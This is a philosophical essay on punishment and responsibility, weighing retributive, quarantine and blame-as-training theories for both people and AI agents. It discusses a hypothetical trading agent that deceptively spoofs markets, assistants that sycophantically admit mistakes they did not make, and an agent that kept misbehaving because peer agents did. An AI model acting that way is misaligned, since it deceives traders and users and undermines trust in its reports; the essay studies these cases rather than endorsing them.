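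Retributivists can explain what is wrong with framing an innocent man, but they also have to explain why the murderer on Kant's island should die. His death won't bring back his victim or protect anyone else. Retributivists usually answer that it is fitting for guilty people to suffer. Stanley Benn objects in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment* (1958) that this only repeats what they were supposed to justify.

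The British philosopher W. D. Ross tried to support the idea by comparing two universes with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, while in the other the reverse is true. Nearly everyone prefers the first, but they may do so only because the virtuous are happy there. If we make the virtuous equally happy in both universes and change only whether the vicious are miserable or content, it is much less obvious that misery is an improvement.

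Hegel admitted that if crime and punishment were both simply evils, it would be unreasonable to want punishment just because a crime had already happened. But he thought that a criminal acts as if his victim had no rights, and that punishment shows this is false. This gives the state a reason to respond. However, a public verdict and an order to compensate the victim would also show that the victim has rights, so Hegel needs a further reason why the criminal must suffer.

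Wrongful convictions create another problem. If one convict in fifty is innocent, a state that punishes 1,000 convicts will punish about 20 innocent people. A utilitarian can try to justify this by pointing to the crimes the system prevents. A retributivist who cares only about desert can point only to the deserved suffering of the other 980, and it is hard to believe that this makes up for what happens to the 20.

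A more modest retributivist could say that nobody should suffer more than they deserve, without claiming that it is good for people to suffer as much as they deserve. She would protect the innocent man from the sheriff and the fare dodger from the £1,000 fine, and she could let the last murderer live. But she would need another reason to punish anyone, and the obvious one is that punishment prevents crime.

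### Machines as mere means

Nerantzi and Sartor accept much of what Hegel says about people. They write that nobody today seriously defends punishing humans for the sake of good consequences alone (though Smart came close), and agree that a strict economic policy of deterrence would violate offenders' moral rights. But they think this objection doesn't apply to an AI agent that maximises profit, because it has no moral rights. Hegel might have agreed, since he objected to treating people like dogs but not to treating dogs that way.

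Nerantzi and Sartor are probably right that the trading agent has no rights, but they offer little support for this claim. Mostly they argue that such machines can't respond to moral reasons. This shows that we can't blame the machines, but we might still be able to wrong them. A newborn baby can't respond to moral reasons either, and we can certainly wrong a baby. Nerantzi and Sartor also quote a remark that nobody in the field is trying to make AI systems conscious. But engineers sometimes produce things they didn't intend, such as the trading agent's spoofing.

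Even if the agent has no rights, the people affected by the punishment do. The regulator who deletes an innocent copy on television still deceives investors, and shareholders who may have done nothing wrong still bear the cost of an enormous fine.

It would matter much more if some machines were moral patients, meaning that their interests counted morally for their own sake. Dogs are moral patients, although we don't hold them responsible for what they do. Suppose a dog bites a child and runs away, and a villager shoots another dog of the same breed so that the parents will feel safe. The villager has seriously wronged the second dog, even though it didn't need a fair trial. If the unoffending copy were a moral patient, the regulator's broadcast would be wrong for the same reason.

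A utilitarian would also have to count the machine's suffering. Bentham said that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Nerantzi and Sartor treat their hypothetical sanction of 100 units as a loss in the agent's calculations, but they don't count it as a harm to the agent in society's calculations. If the sanction hurt the agent, it would be justified only if it prevented enough harm to other people to outweigh the agent's suffering. Fining a model that somehow suffered from the fine but couldn't learn about it would be pointless cruelty.

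A regulator might fine an agent a few times a year, but a learning system can receive millions of negative scores during training. If those scores hurt, training would cause far more suffering than legal punishment, and almost none of that suffering would be a response to wrongdoing.

We can take some precautions without knowing whether a machine can suffer. If engineers can stop the spoofing either by editing the agent or by a method that might hurt it, they should edit it. A firm that retires a model can keep the file instead of deleting it, which costs very little. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because of uncertainty about the models' welfare.

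An agent that was a moral patient but cared only about profit would be in much the same position as a dog. We think it is acceptable to train dogs, even with mild penalties, as long as the training does some good and we don't hurt them more than necessary. Nerantzi and Sartor's sanctions could meet those conditions. Their scheme would need rules about the agent's welfare, but it wouldn't have to depend on what the agent deserved.

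A machine that could also understand moral reasons would have a stronger claim. Hart's limit would then protect the unoffending copy as it protects an innocent person. Retraining would look like the compulsory cure that Lewis feared, since the engineers would decide what was wrong with the machine's values and keep changing those values until satisfied. If Morris is right about people, the engineers would have to reason with the machine before rewriting it. They could still suspend it first, as a court can hold a dangerous defendant until trial.

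## Theories that do without desert or rebuild it

Someone who doubts that anyone has basic desert still has to decide what to do about a violent burglar or a trading agent that spoofs the market. If usefulness alone justifies punishment, a sheriff could be justified in framing an innocent man. Several philosophers have looked for a practice that rules this out without relying on basic desert.

### Responsibility as openness to influence

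Moritz Schlick led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who thought that many old philosophical problems were only confusions about language. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), he argued that the problem of free will was one of them. Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will*, explains that Schlick blamed the word "law". A law against theft can compel people to act against their wishes, but a law of nature only describes what happens, as the laws of astronomy describe how the planets move. So a greedy trader whose spoofing follows the laws of psychology still acts freely, as long as nobody forces him and nothing stops him from doing what he wants.

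Schlick thought that when we ask who is responsible for an act, we want to know whom to punish. He considered retributive punishment close to barbaric, and called proper punishment "an educative measure", which gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to copy it. For him, the responsible person is therefore the one whose motives we need to change.

This explains several ordinary verdicts. If a robber points a gun at a cashier and she hands over the money, we blame the robber, because his motives are the ones that need changing. We don't blame people with severe mental illness if threats and promises can't alter what they do. We don't blame a burglar's great-grandfather for the burglary, because we can't tell how much he contributed and can't influence him anyway. Determinism doesn't threaten responsibility in this sense. Schlick thought responsibility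 needs causes, since no penalty could influence an uncaused choice.

In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, Smart (1961) defended a similar view with the example of a schoolboy, Tommy, who hasn't done his homework. If Tommy is lazy, the threat of punishment may get him to do it next time. If the work is simply too hard for him, threats are pointless, and so is holding him responsible. Smart distinguished holding someone responsible from merely grading him, as when we say that a man sings badly without suggesting that he could help it.

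### Dogs, dead men and spam filters

C. A. Campbell thought that Schlick had misdescribed what people mean by responsibility. In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, Campbell (1951) imagines a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may stop it from taking chops again, so on Schlick's account the dog is morally responsible, which is not what people ordinarily think. The same account would make a two-year-old responsible if a scolding stopped the child from pulling the cat's tail.

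Campbell adds cases about adults. We hold people responsible for troubles they caused long ago, even when they are dead and can no longer be punished. We make allowances for a criminal who had a terrible childhood, though we have no reason to think he responds to punishment less than other criminals do. And we might put pressure on a sincere but muddled man who endangers the public out of a sense of duty, without thinking him at all wicked.

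Bonicalzi finds this criticism unpersuasive, because Schlick needs only the theoretical possibility of influencing someone. The Vienna Circle held a similar view about meaning, on which a claim about a mountain on the far side of the moon made sense before anyone could go and look. Campbell had anticipated this reply and answered that Schlick cares about responsibility only because it helps society control what people do next, and nobody can control the dead. Even if Bonicalzi's reply works for the dead, it doesn't resolve the case of the dog, because the dog's master can influence it.

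Campbell's explanation is that the dog couldn't help taking the chops, because its act was a link in a chain of causes, whereas we suppose that people can break the chain. But P. F. Strawson and Wallace would prefer a simpler explanation, that the dog doesn't understand that the chops belong to someone or that taking them wrongs him. So we can accept Campbell's objection without accepting his theory of free will.

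Machines strengthen the objection. Suppose a spam filter throws away a job offer. The owner clicks "not spam", and the filter adjusts and lets the next offer through. The correction changed the filter's conduct, so by Schlick's test it was apparently responsible for losing the first offer. Any system that people train with penalties passes this test, because all a training penalty does is change later behaviour. A language model would be responsible during training but not after its developers fixed its weights and released it, even though the released version is the one the public uses.

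Schlick could tighten the test by counting only agents that change because they expect a penalty. This would exclude the spam filter, which expects nothing. But a dog that has learned to leave the chops alone when its master is in the room presumably does expect a penalty, and the trading agent calculates one. Nerantzi and Sartor say that this kind of agent can be deterred but not blamed. Schlick and Smart can't say that, because on their account an agent that we can deter is responsible. A regulator could sensibly use their test to decide which systems to fine, but passing the test wouldn't be grounds for condemning a system.

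### The quarantine model

In 1907 the New York health authorities confined Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without feeling ill. She had infected several of the families she worked for without knowing it. Most people would say she wasn't to blame, but the city could still stop her from cooking for other people.

Pereboom starts from cases like this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state may confine someone who carries a deadly disease, even if she isn't to blame for carrying it.
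2. It may do so because people have a right to defend themselves and each other, and this right doesn't depend on blame.
3. A violent offender can be as dangerous to other people as a carrier is.
4. So the state may confine a violent offender, even if nobody ever has basic desert.

Pereboom (2021), in *Crime Protection and Compassion*, presents this as the best basis for criminal justice. Caruso, in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, develops it into what he calls the public health-quarantine model. Both think we have good reasons to reject basic desert, but a state that was merely unsure about it could use the argument too.

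The comparison with disease also limits what the state may do. It may restrain only people who pose a serious threat, and only as far as the threat requires. If taking away a man's driving licence would protect everyone, the state may not imprison him. It also has to look after the people it confines, and it may not make prison harsh to teach them a lesson, just as a hospital doesn't mistreat patients in isolation. A good health service also tries to prevent epidemics, for example by cleaning the water supply. Caruso wants the state to give similar priority to changing the social conditions that lead to crime, alongside rehabilitation and incapacitation.

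Mallon's later history shows how hard it is to find the least restrictive measure. The city released her in 1910 on condition that she never cook for a living again. She went back to cooking under a false name, and in 1915 she caused an outbreak at a maternity hospital. The authorities then confined her until she died in 1938.

Most quarantines are much shorter than that, because doctors know how long a disease takes to appear, but nobody knows how long a burglar will remain dangerous. The model therefore risks the open-ended detention that C. S. Lewis feared. It does require the state to restrict people as little as possible, so a detainee can demand release when a milder measure would do, but he still has to convince somebody that he is safe.

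A purely protective model also seems to leave out deterrence. Pereboom allows some punishment to deter others, within limits he takes from Kant's rule against using people merely as means. Those limits might permit a moderate fine for fare dodging, but a crushing fine meant mainly to frighten other passengers would be much harder to defend.

### Confining a trading agent

Pereboom and Caruso developed the model for people, but it doesn't require the dangerous thing to be guilty, so it extends easily to machines. Suppose the regulator learns that the trading agent has been spoofing. The exchange could limit the size of the agent's orders, or require each order to stay open for at least a few seconds, which would make fake orders risky because someone might fill them. The firm could move the agent to a simulated market while engineers looked for the fault, or shut it down for good. Under the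 model, the regulator should choose the mildest of these measures that protects other traders. She should also try to prevent the next case, perhaps by making firms test their agents in a simulated market before release.

If one of a thousand identical copies has spoofed, the model lets the regulator withdraw them all, since she doesn't have to claim that the others are guilty.

But the right of self-defence, which helps justify Mallon's quarantine, may not be needed here. She had a right to her liberty, so the city needed a strong reason to override it. If the trading agent has no rights, restricting it overrides none, just as recalling faulty brakes doesn't violate any rights of the brakes. For such an agent, the quarantine model amounts to ordinary product safety, and the model's limits protect the firm and its customers from needless losses.

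The limits would protect the machine itself if it were a moral patient. A regulator would then have to prefer blocking one of the machine's tools to suspending the machine, and suspending it to deleting it. She would also owe it decent treatment while it was suspended, though it is hard to say what that would involve for a program that isn't running.

### Smilansky's "funishment"

The philosopher Saul Smilansky asks what we owe prisoners who don't deserve to be in prison but lose years of their lives for other people's safety. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, he argues that hard determinists, who think determinism is true and rules out responsibility, would have to replace punishment with what he calls "funishment". They could still separate dangerous offenders from society, but would have to compensate them for their lost liberty with very generous conditions, like those of a good hotel.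 These conditions wouldn't deter anyone, so more people would commit crimes, more victims would suffer, and the state would have to detain more offenders at great expense. Smilansky calls this a "practical reductio", meaning that the view defeats itself in practice.

Becker's condition for deterrence shows how little compensation it would take. Suppose again that spoofing brings a trader 60 more than lawful trading and that the regulator catches one spoofer in five. If detention costs the trader *S* and the state gives him compensation worth *C*, it deters him only if

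0.2 × (*S* − *C*) > 60,

which means that *S* − *C* must exceed 300. If detention costs him 400, compensation of 100 is already enough to remove the deterrent. Full compensation makes *C* equal to *S*, and then even certain detection wouldn't deter him.

In *Does Hard Determinism Require “Funishment” Instead of Punishment?*, a review of Smilansky's paper, Ferzan (2011) says readers might question whether citizens owe prisoners that much, whether crime would become attractive, and whether a practical reductio counts against a theory. She thinks Smilansky defends each step with great care.

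The first step is still the most doubtful. Full compensation would cancel deterrence by definition, but it isn't clear that a blameless detainee is owed full compensation. The victims of crime are blameless too, and if every improvement to the prisons meant that more people were robbed or killed, those people could also complain that they were being harmed for someone else's benefit. A hard determinist can look for a fair balance between the two groups, probably somewhere between a harsh prison and a hotel. Some detainees would then be compensated for less than they lost, which is sad and perhaps unjust. Retributivists also accept some injustice when they support courts that they know will convict innocent people by mistake.

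Evidence about the second step is harder to find. Norway has unusually humane prisons, and Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues found that time in them made offenders less likely to reoffend. They compared defendants who happened to get strict judges with similar defendants who got lenient ones, so the result is fairly convincing. But Smilansky worries that people who haven't offended might stop being afraid to, and a study of convicted offenders can't show whether that would happen. Norwegian prisons also fall far short of full compensation.

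A practical reductio doesn't show that a theory is false, since a theory can be true even if acting on it would be disastrous. Smilansky's argument instead threatens the claim that society could safely live without desert. In a later paper, he argues that it would be a dangerous and morally irresponsible gamble to put "denialism" into practice, his term for the view that nobody has free will or deserves anything. Pereboom and Caruso could reply that keeping retribution is also a gamble, because if they are right about desert, states have been deliberately harming people who didn't deserve it for as long as prisons have existed.

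None of this has much force for a machine that has no welfare. Withdrawing the trading agent does not harm it, so nobody owes it compensation, and the regulator can set whatever sanction she needs. No established practice would be at risk either, since no society relies on punishing machines to keep order.

But the objection still applies to the firm, which did nothing wrong and loses valuable software when the regulator withdraws the agent. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, the British government slaughtered millions of farm animals, many of them healthy, and compensated the farmers. If the regulator compensated firms in the same way, they would have less reason to build safe agents, but if she paid them nothing, they would have more reason to hide the spoofing. She faces a small version of Smilansky's problem, though firms, unlike prisoners, can insure against their losses.

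The objection would apply better to a machine that can be better or worse off and is good at calculating than to any human being. People might dread detention however pleasant it was, but such a machine would be indifferent to a penalty that came with full compensation. Its engineers would have to rely on something other than deterrence, such as repairing the fault.

### Blame as training in moral reasons

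The quarantine model protects the public, but it barely addresses the resentment of a person who has been cheated. Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer want to keep blame and justify it partly by its benefits to the people blamed.

*Building Better Beings* (Vargas 2013) justifies praise and blame on the grounds that they help people become, and remain, sensitive to moral considerations. Vargas calls this the agency cultivation model. The benefits justify the practice as a whole, and its rules then settle particular cases, much as Rawls's legislator and judge answer different questions. On this model, whether the trader deserves blame depends on whether he could recognise and respond to the moral reasons against spoofing, and whether he showed too little regard for the people he deceived, not on whether blaming him would do any good.

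This deals with most of Campbell's cases. We can blame the dead man because he had the relevant capacity when he acted. The muddled man isn't wicked, since he meant well, though we may still have to restrain him. Vargas also thinks people's capacities depend on their circumstances, which gives him a reason to make allowances for someone who grew up surrounded by violence. The dog can't respond to moral reasons, so it doesn't deserve blame, however well it responds to scolding.

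McGeer's *Scaffolding Agency* (2018) raises a difficulty for theories that require this kind of capacity. When a fragile glass survives a fall, we attribute it to luck. Suppose the trader had the capacity to respond to moral reasons but failed to use it. If that failure was also a matter of luck, he seems to deserve sympathy. If he was too lazy to think, we can ask whether he had the capacity to overcome his laziness and, if so, why he didn't use it. McGeer thinks this question will recur as long as we look only at the moment of the act.

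McGeer suggests that responding to moral reasons is like a skill. It comes in degrees, it grows with practice and fades without it, and people need feedback to keep it up. Much of that feedback is blame. Suppose you tell a friend that he humiliated you at dinner. He sees what he did, feels bad and promises to be more careful, and you forgive him. Or he gets angry because he thinks you are being unfair, and you argue until one of you sees something they had missed. Either way, somebody has probably become better at noticing what matters. McGeer calls blame "proleptic" because it treats people as having an ability that the blame itself helps to bring out. She thinks that when we tell someone "you could have done otherwise", we are mainly urging him to do better, as a coach might.

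On her view, a responsible agent is one who is open to this sort of influence and experiences it as a moral demand. That sounds close to Schlick's view, but the last condition excludes the dog. A dog can learn that taking chops leads to shouting, but it can't understand the shouting as a complaint or answer that the complaint is unfair. Small children are only beginning to do these things, and adults who reproach them are helping them learn.

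Jefferson, in *Instrumentalism about moral responsibility revisited*, also defines responsible agents by their ability to develop and maintain moral agency through being held responsible by others, whereas Vargas describes the capacity independently of that practice. The difference matters for a fanatic who can follow any moral argument but no longer cares what anyone thinks of him. Vargas can call him responsible because he has the capacity. To call him responsible, McGeer and Jefferson have to say that blame could still influence him, which may be true of most fanatics but perhaps not of all.

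Other people's reactions can also make someone worse. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025) looks at street gangs and at online incel communities, where men encourage each other's resentment of women for rejecting them. In such groups, other members can weaken someone's sensitivity to moral reasons and his motivation to act on them. A gang that shames a member for showing mercy, for example, influences him by the same means as blame that improves people. This limits Vargas and McGeer's justification to practices of blame that improve people, but doesn't refute it.

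### Which machines could take part

The trading agent couldn't take part in McGeer's kind of exchange, because it responds to a fine but wouldn't understand a complaint about deceiving people. Vargas would also exclude it, since it can't detect moral considerations.

Cogley's robot, with its painless "machine guilt", has a better claim, because it can answer its critics. Vargas's view that capacities depend on circumstances might also suit a military robot that understood surrender but nothing about promises. McGeer is harder to interpret. She requires agents to experience blame as a moral demand, and she speculates that human emotional sensitivities will prove important. The robot fails if "experience" means a feeling, but qualifies if it is enough to understand the demand and change because of it.

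When someone reproaches a language model for a deceptive answer, it will often apologise, explain what was wrong and do better for the rest of the conversation. But unless the model keeps a memory or its developers retrain it, the improvement disappears when the conversation ends, whereas McGeer is describing a skill that develops over time. An apology also shows sensitivity to reasons only if it depends on whether the criticism is right. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made when a user questioned a correct answer. Those models are long out of date, but it is still worth testing whether a model can resist unfair criticism, because an agent that can't isn't doing its part in the argument.

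The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents might learn bad behavior from each other. One agent carried on because its peers were doing the same, so its audience seems to have reinforced its behavior rather than challenging it.

Even if engineers build a machine that can take part, it doesn't follow that people should blame it. Vargas justifies blame by its success in cultivating moral agency. There is often no better method for people, but engineers may have one for machines. If retraining made a machine more sensitive to moral reasons, and did so more reliably than reproach, the case for blaming it would be much weaker than the case for blaming a person. But if retraining improved only the machine's behaviour and not its understanding, criticism and argument might be the way to teach it, as they are with people.

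### The desert that comes back

Vargas and McGeer both say that wrongdoers can deserve blame, but neither theory supplies the basic desert that retributivists want. For Vargas, a wrongdoer deserves blame much as a footballer who handles the ball deserves to concede a free kick, under a rule that exists for its benefits.

The benefits could therefore favour an unfair rule. Suppose that people became more considerate if everyone blamed careful drivers for unavoidable accidents. Vargas can reply that this would teach people to fear bad luck, not to respond to moral reasons, and he is probably right. A retributivist would object that his reply depends on the effects of the blame, because she thinks it is wrong to blame the careful driver whatever it teaches anyone.

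McGeer argues that people with a developing moral skill deserve the criticism that helps them improve it, because withholding it would fail to respect them as persons. Retributivists like Morris think respect calls for punishment instead. McGeer's argument supports telling the trader that he has cheated people and expecting him to answer for it, but it doesn't show that he deserves to suffer in prison. A review of Michael McKenna's *Responsibility and Desert* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that, in theories of basic desert, treating people badly needs a stronger justification than feeling angry with them, because it more clearly sets back their interests.

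Kant's example of the last murderer shows how far apart the two sides remain. On McGeer's view, the islanders could have a reason to tell the murderer, before they sail away, what he did to his victim, because he might still come to understand it. Her view gives them no reason to execute him, and it gives no one a reason to delete a model that will never run again, even if the model once fully understood what it was doing.

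## What punishing a machine would do for victims and the law

When the trading agent's fake orders move the market, the people on the other side of its trades lose money. One of them might want the agent deleted even after hearing that engineers have repaired it and that it can't deserve anything, and deleting it might give her some satisfaction. A court that convicted the agent would also publicly condemn market manipulation, and the loss of valuable software would pressure firms to build safer agents. These benefits all go to people, so punishing a machine could produce them even if the machine didn't suffer and wasn't to blame.

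### Whether people want to punish machines

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 people in the United States about harm in medicine and war. Each participant read one story, in which the culprit was an AI program, a robot or a human, acting alone or under human supervision. Participants rated the culprit on scales from 0 to 3. The average ratings for AI programs and robots were nearly the same, so the table combines them.

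| | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible it was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much to punish it | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Before reading the story, the participants assigned to a machine also rated what they thought punishing one would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89), though they thought a machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay a fine. A second survey, of a demographically representative sample of 244 people, gave similar results.

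Lima and colleagues call this a contradiction, because people want to punish machines but don't expect the punishment to work. The contradiction is somewhat weaker than it looks from the averages. Many participants didn't want the machine punished at all, and those who wanted more punishment also tended to have more faith in deterrence (a correlation of 0.34) and retribution (0.28). Someone who doesn't expect punishment to deter a machine can also consistently want to punish it in the hope of frightening its manufacturer. Participants who believed that machines could reform wanted no more punishment than those who didn't, so the data don't support Lima and colleagues' suggestion that people may mainly be hoping to reform the machine.

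People may react differently when a machine wrongs them personally. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and play a game for a $20 prize. Robovie misjudged their performance and refused them the prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held the robot morally accountable to some degree, less than they would have held a person but more than a vending machine. But people who hold a robot accountable for denying them $20 may not want a court to punish it.

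Ungless and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a computer program deceived people and gave them an unfair share of a joint fund. Participants gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. So people's impulse to punish can conflict with what they think on reflection.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people attribute guilty knowledge to robots. It presented 513 Americans with a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill, while in others a dry season left many people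 with serious health problems.

When the story said that Jarvis knew, participants agreed that he did, to about the same extent for the robot as for the employee and the company. Their agreement alone could just mean that they had read the story carefully, but Stuart and Kneer also offered weaker descriptions, such as "had information" or the word "knew" in quotation marks, and participants didn't prefer these for the robot. They apparently meant it literally, although some may have been imagining a much more advanced robot than any that existed.

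Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made by far the biggest difference to how much participants blamed him. Participants generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. But each version of the story had only about 43 readers, and this drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't. If the effect is real, engineers shouldn't use people's blame as a training penalty, because the robot would get a lighter penalty for doing more harm.

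None of these experiments can show that a machine deserves punishment, because the participants had no special knowledge of what goes on inside one. Wide support among medieval villagers for hanging pigs would not have shown that the pigs deserved it. But surveys can show what people think blame requires. Stuart and Kneer's participants cared mainly about what Jarvis knew, which fits theories that connect blame with the wrongdoer's state of mind. The findings matter more directly if legal guilt is something a society ascribes, as Simmler and Markwalder think.

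### Revenge on the robot itself

The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues in "Revenge Against Robots" (2018) that taking revenge on a robot "may be necessary to create psychological satisfaction in those whom robots harm". Punishing the manufacturer instead may not satisfy victims, she argues, because they can't choose where their satisfaction comes from and may need to get it from whatever appears to have hurt them. For example, if a kitchen robot crushes a man's hand, he may take little comfort in a fine on a company he has never dealt with while the robot is still in his kitchen.

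Mulligan's argument rests on the victim's satisfaction, not on desert or control. Smashing the robot could satisfy the man even if the robot was blameless and the last of its kind. In one respect, this is a better argument for revenge on machines than for revenge on people. A utilitarian who counts a victim's pleasure in revenge must also count the suffering of the person punished, but if the robot feels nothing, the only cost may be the price of the robot.

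Abbott and Sarch worry that punishing machines to satisfy angry people would be giving in to mob justice. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that if it is unjust for people to demand blood, it is also unjust to give it to them, even when that would be prudent. This is a good objection to hanging an innocent man, but it is less clear who is wronged if the man with the crushed hand destroys his own unfeeling robot. Abbott and Sarch also mention Kate Darling's argument that the law should protect robots from cruelty, partly because people who are cruel to robots might become crueller to each other. Kant said much the same about cruelty to dogs. If Darling is right about the psychology, revenge on robots could lead to people being harmed.

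Revenge on a machine may also be disappointing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment*, Eng and Yam (2026) found in experiments that people thought machines could do wrong and punished them for it, but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than people who punished humans. They tested two possible reasons, that punishment is a way of communicating with the wrongdoer and that it is a way of getting even with them. Their later studies replicated only some of the findings, and they conclude that punishing machines doesn't consistently restore a sense of justice.

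This evidence weakens Mulligan's argument without refuting it. The trading agent's victims can't choose between punishing a guilty machine and a guilty human, because no human is guilty. Deleting the agent might satisfy them a little more than doing nothing, but they would also want to know whether it would satisfy them more than getting their money back with an apology from the firm.

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims of a harmful AI remain dissatisfied whatever the law does about it. They suspect that this will be a particular problem for AI without a body, since destroying a car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of some software. A victim who watched an engineer delete the trading agent would see him type a command. She might be more satisfied if she believed that the agent feared deletion, but that belief would be mistaken, and a court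 that encouraged it would be deceiving her.

### Danaher's retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that the wish to punish will cause trouble as machines do more of what people used to do. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
2. As robots take over more activities and act more independently, they will cause more harm.
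3. So people will want to punish the robots, or the people who made them.
4. Often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. So people will want retribution when there is no fitting target for it.

Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap. He supports the first step by citing the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people tend to punish in proportion to blame even when they say they favour deterrence. He supports the fourth by arguing that robots probably lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and that their makers may have neither intended nor recklessly risked the harm. If dozens of programmers each made a small mistake, each may deserve a little blame, but the total may fall far short of the seriousness of a death.

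Danaher thinks it is much easier to compensate victims than to find someone who deserves punishment, because the law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or can set up an insurance fund.

A retributivist might say that nothing is missing in these cases, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher agrees that this is correct from a retributivist's point of view, but he is concerned about what people will do when they want to punish someone and can't find anyone who deserves it.

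One danger is that people will pick a scapegoat. Danaher, like Dawkins, uses the example of Basil Fawlty's car, but he uses it to raise an objection to his own argument. If people are happy to thrash a machine, there may be no retribution gap. He replies that they would only be tricking themselves into thinking they had found a culprit, and that manufacturers might encourage this to escape blame. He cites studies in which people held a robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing or looked less human. A manufacturer that wanted its robot to take the blame might therefore make it look more human and stop it from explaining its actions.

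People may also choose a human scapegoat. Some writers propose that a company's senior managers should answer for its robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed in 1946 for atrocities his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he may not have known about them. If the law were as strict with managers, it would punish some who didn't deserve it, but a more lenient law would again leave cases with nobody to punish. In Lima and colleagues' survey, people were ready to blame both the machine and those around it, such as its manufacturer and supervisor. So victims may easily find people to blame, whether or not they are the right ones.

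Danaher also thinks the gap could weaken respect for the law, because people who believe courts let culprits go free may turn to vigilantism. He draws on the legal scholar Paul Robinson and his colleagues, who think most people share fairly fixed intuitions about punishment. Their critics reply that these intuitions differ between cultures and can change. If so, the gap could be an opportunity for people who reject retribution. After enough accidents with nobody to blame, the public might become more interested in preventing the next one, which air accident investigators already try to do.

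### Learning not to want revenge

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, thinks we should change what we want instead of looking for someone to punish. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. People in a city near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, but those vans belonged to a different company, Waymo, and had different safety drivers. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure the attackers were taking revenge for Herzberg, but if they were, they attacked scapegoats.

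His argument relies on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's account of anger:

1. Anger makes punishment seem right in itself, whatever good it does.
2. People evolved to feel this way because punishing had useful effects, such as deterring others from wronging them.
3. So people would feel this way whether or not punishment had any value apart from its effects.
4. So the feeling is no evidence that punishment has such value.

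Kraaijeveld accepts that this applies to human wrongdoers too. Retribution might still be justified, but its defenders would need a better reason than the intuition that it is right. In the meantime, he thinks we are responsible for how we handle the intuition, much as we are for our unconscious prejudices. He suggests rehearsing a plan, such as "if I hear that a robot has hurt someone and I can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution isn't the right response". Psychologists have studied such plans as a way to change automatic reactions, but Kraaijeveld doesn't test his on people angry with robots.

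The argument may discredit too much. Our horror at framing an innocent man presumably also evolved, perhaps because groups that protected their loyal members did better. If an evolutionary origin discredits the feeling that murderers should suffer, a retributivist can ask why it doesn't discredit the feeling that innocent people shouldn't. Kraaijeveld would need to show a difference between the two feelings.

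He could reach his conclusion about robots more easily, though, without any claims about evolution. Even retributivists who trust their anger completely think that only the guilty should suffer. The people in the Waymo vans had done nothing to Herzberg, so these retributivists can condemn the attacks too.

Herzberg's death is also not a clear example of harm without a culprit. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the Uber car to take over if necessary, and investigators found she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The investigators had also criticised Uber's safety culture, so some people think she took the blame for the company's failings. Anyone who follows Kraaijeveld's advice should first make sure that nobody is to blame.

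### Abbott and Sarch's case for punishing AI

Abbott and Sarch begin with an art project from 2015. A program called Random Darknet Shopper received $100 in bitcoin each week and spent it on an online market. It bought ecstasy tablets and a Hungarian passport. A Swiss gallery exhibited these purchases until the police seized them and the program. They later returned everything except the drugs.

Prosecutors could have charged the artists, at least under American law, so Abbott and Sarch invent a harder case. A program that buys course materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material and send it to student housing, and students die. The programmers and the university took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen this, so no human is guilty, as with the trading agent's spoofing.

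Abbott and Sarch's main argument for convicting the program is that it would deter people. Unlike Nerantzi and Sartor, who want to influence an agent's own calculations, they assume that AI systems generally won't respond to criminal law. But if a court orders a program destroyed, its owner loses something valuable, so developers, owners and users have a reason to be more careful. This is a control-based justification, but the court punishes the program in the hope of controlling people.

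They add that a conviction could express society's condemnation of the harm and reaffirm the victims' rights. If most people come to see robots as blameworthy, a legal system that never condemns them might also lose some of its authority. A possible drawback is that condemning a program might suggest it is a responsible member of society like anyone else.

In Abbott and Sarch's theory, desert mostly limits punishment. Nobody should suffer more than they deserve, but they think this limit doesn't protect an AI system, since it has no interests. A more serious problem is that criminal law applies only to those who are capable of guilt. They consider three ways around this:

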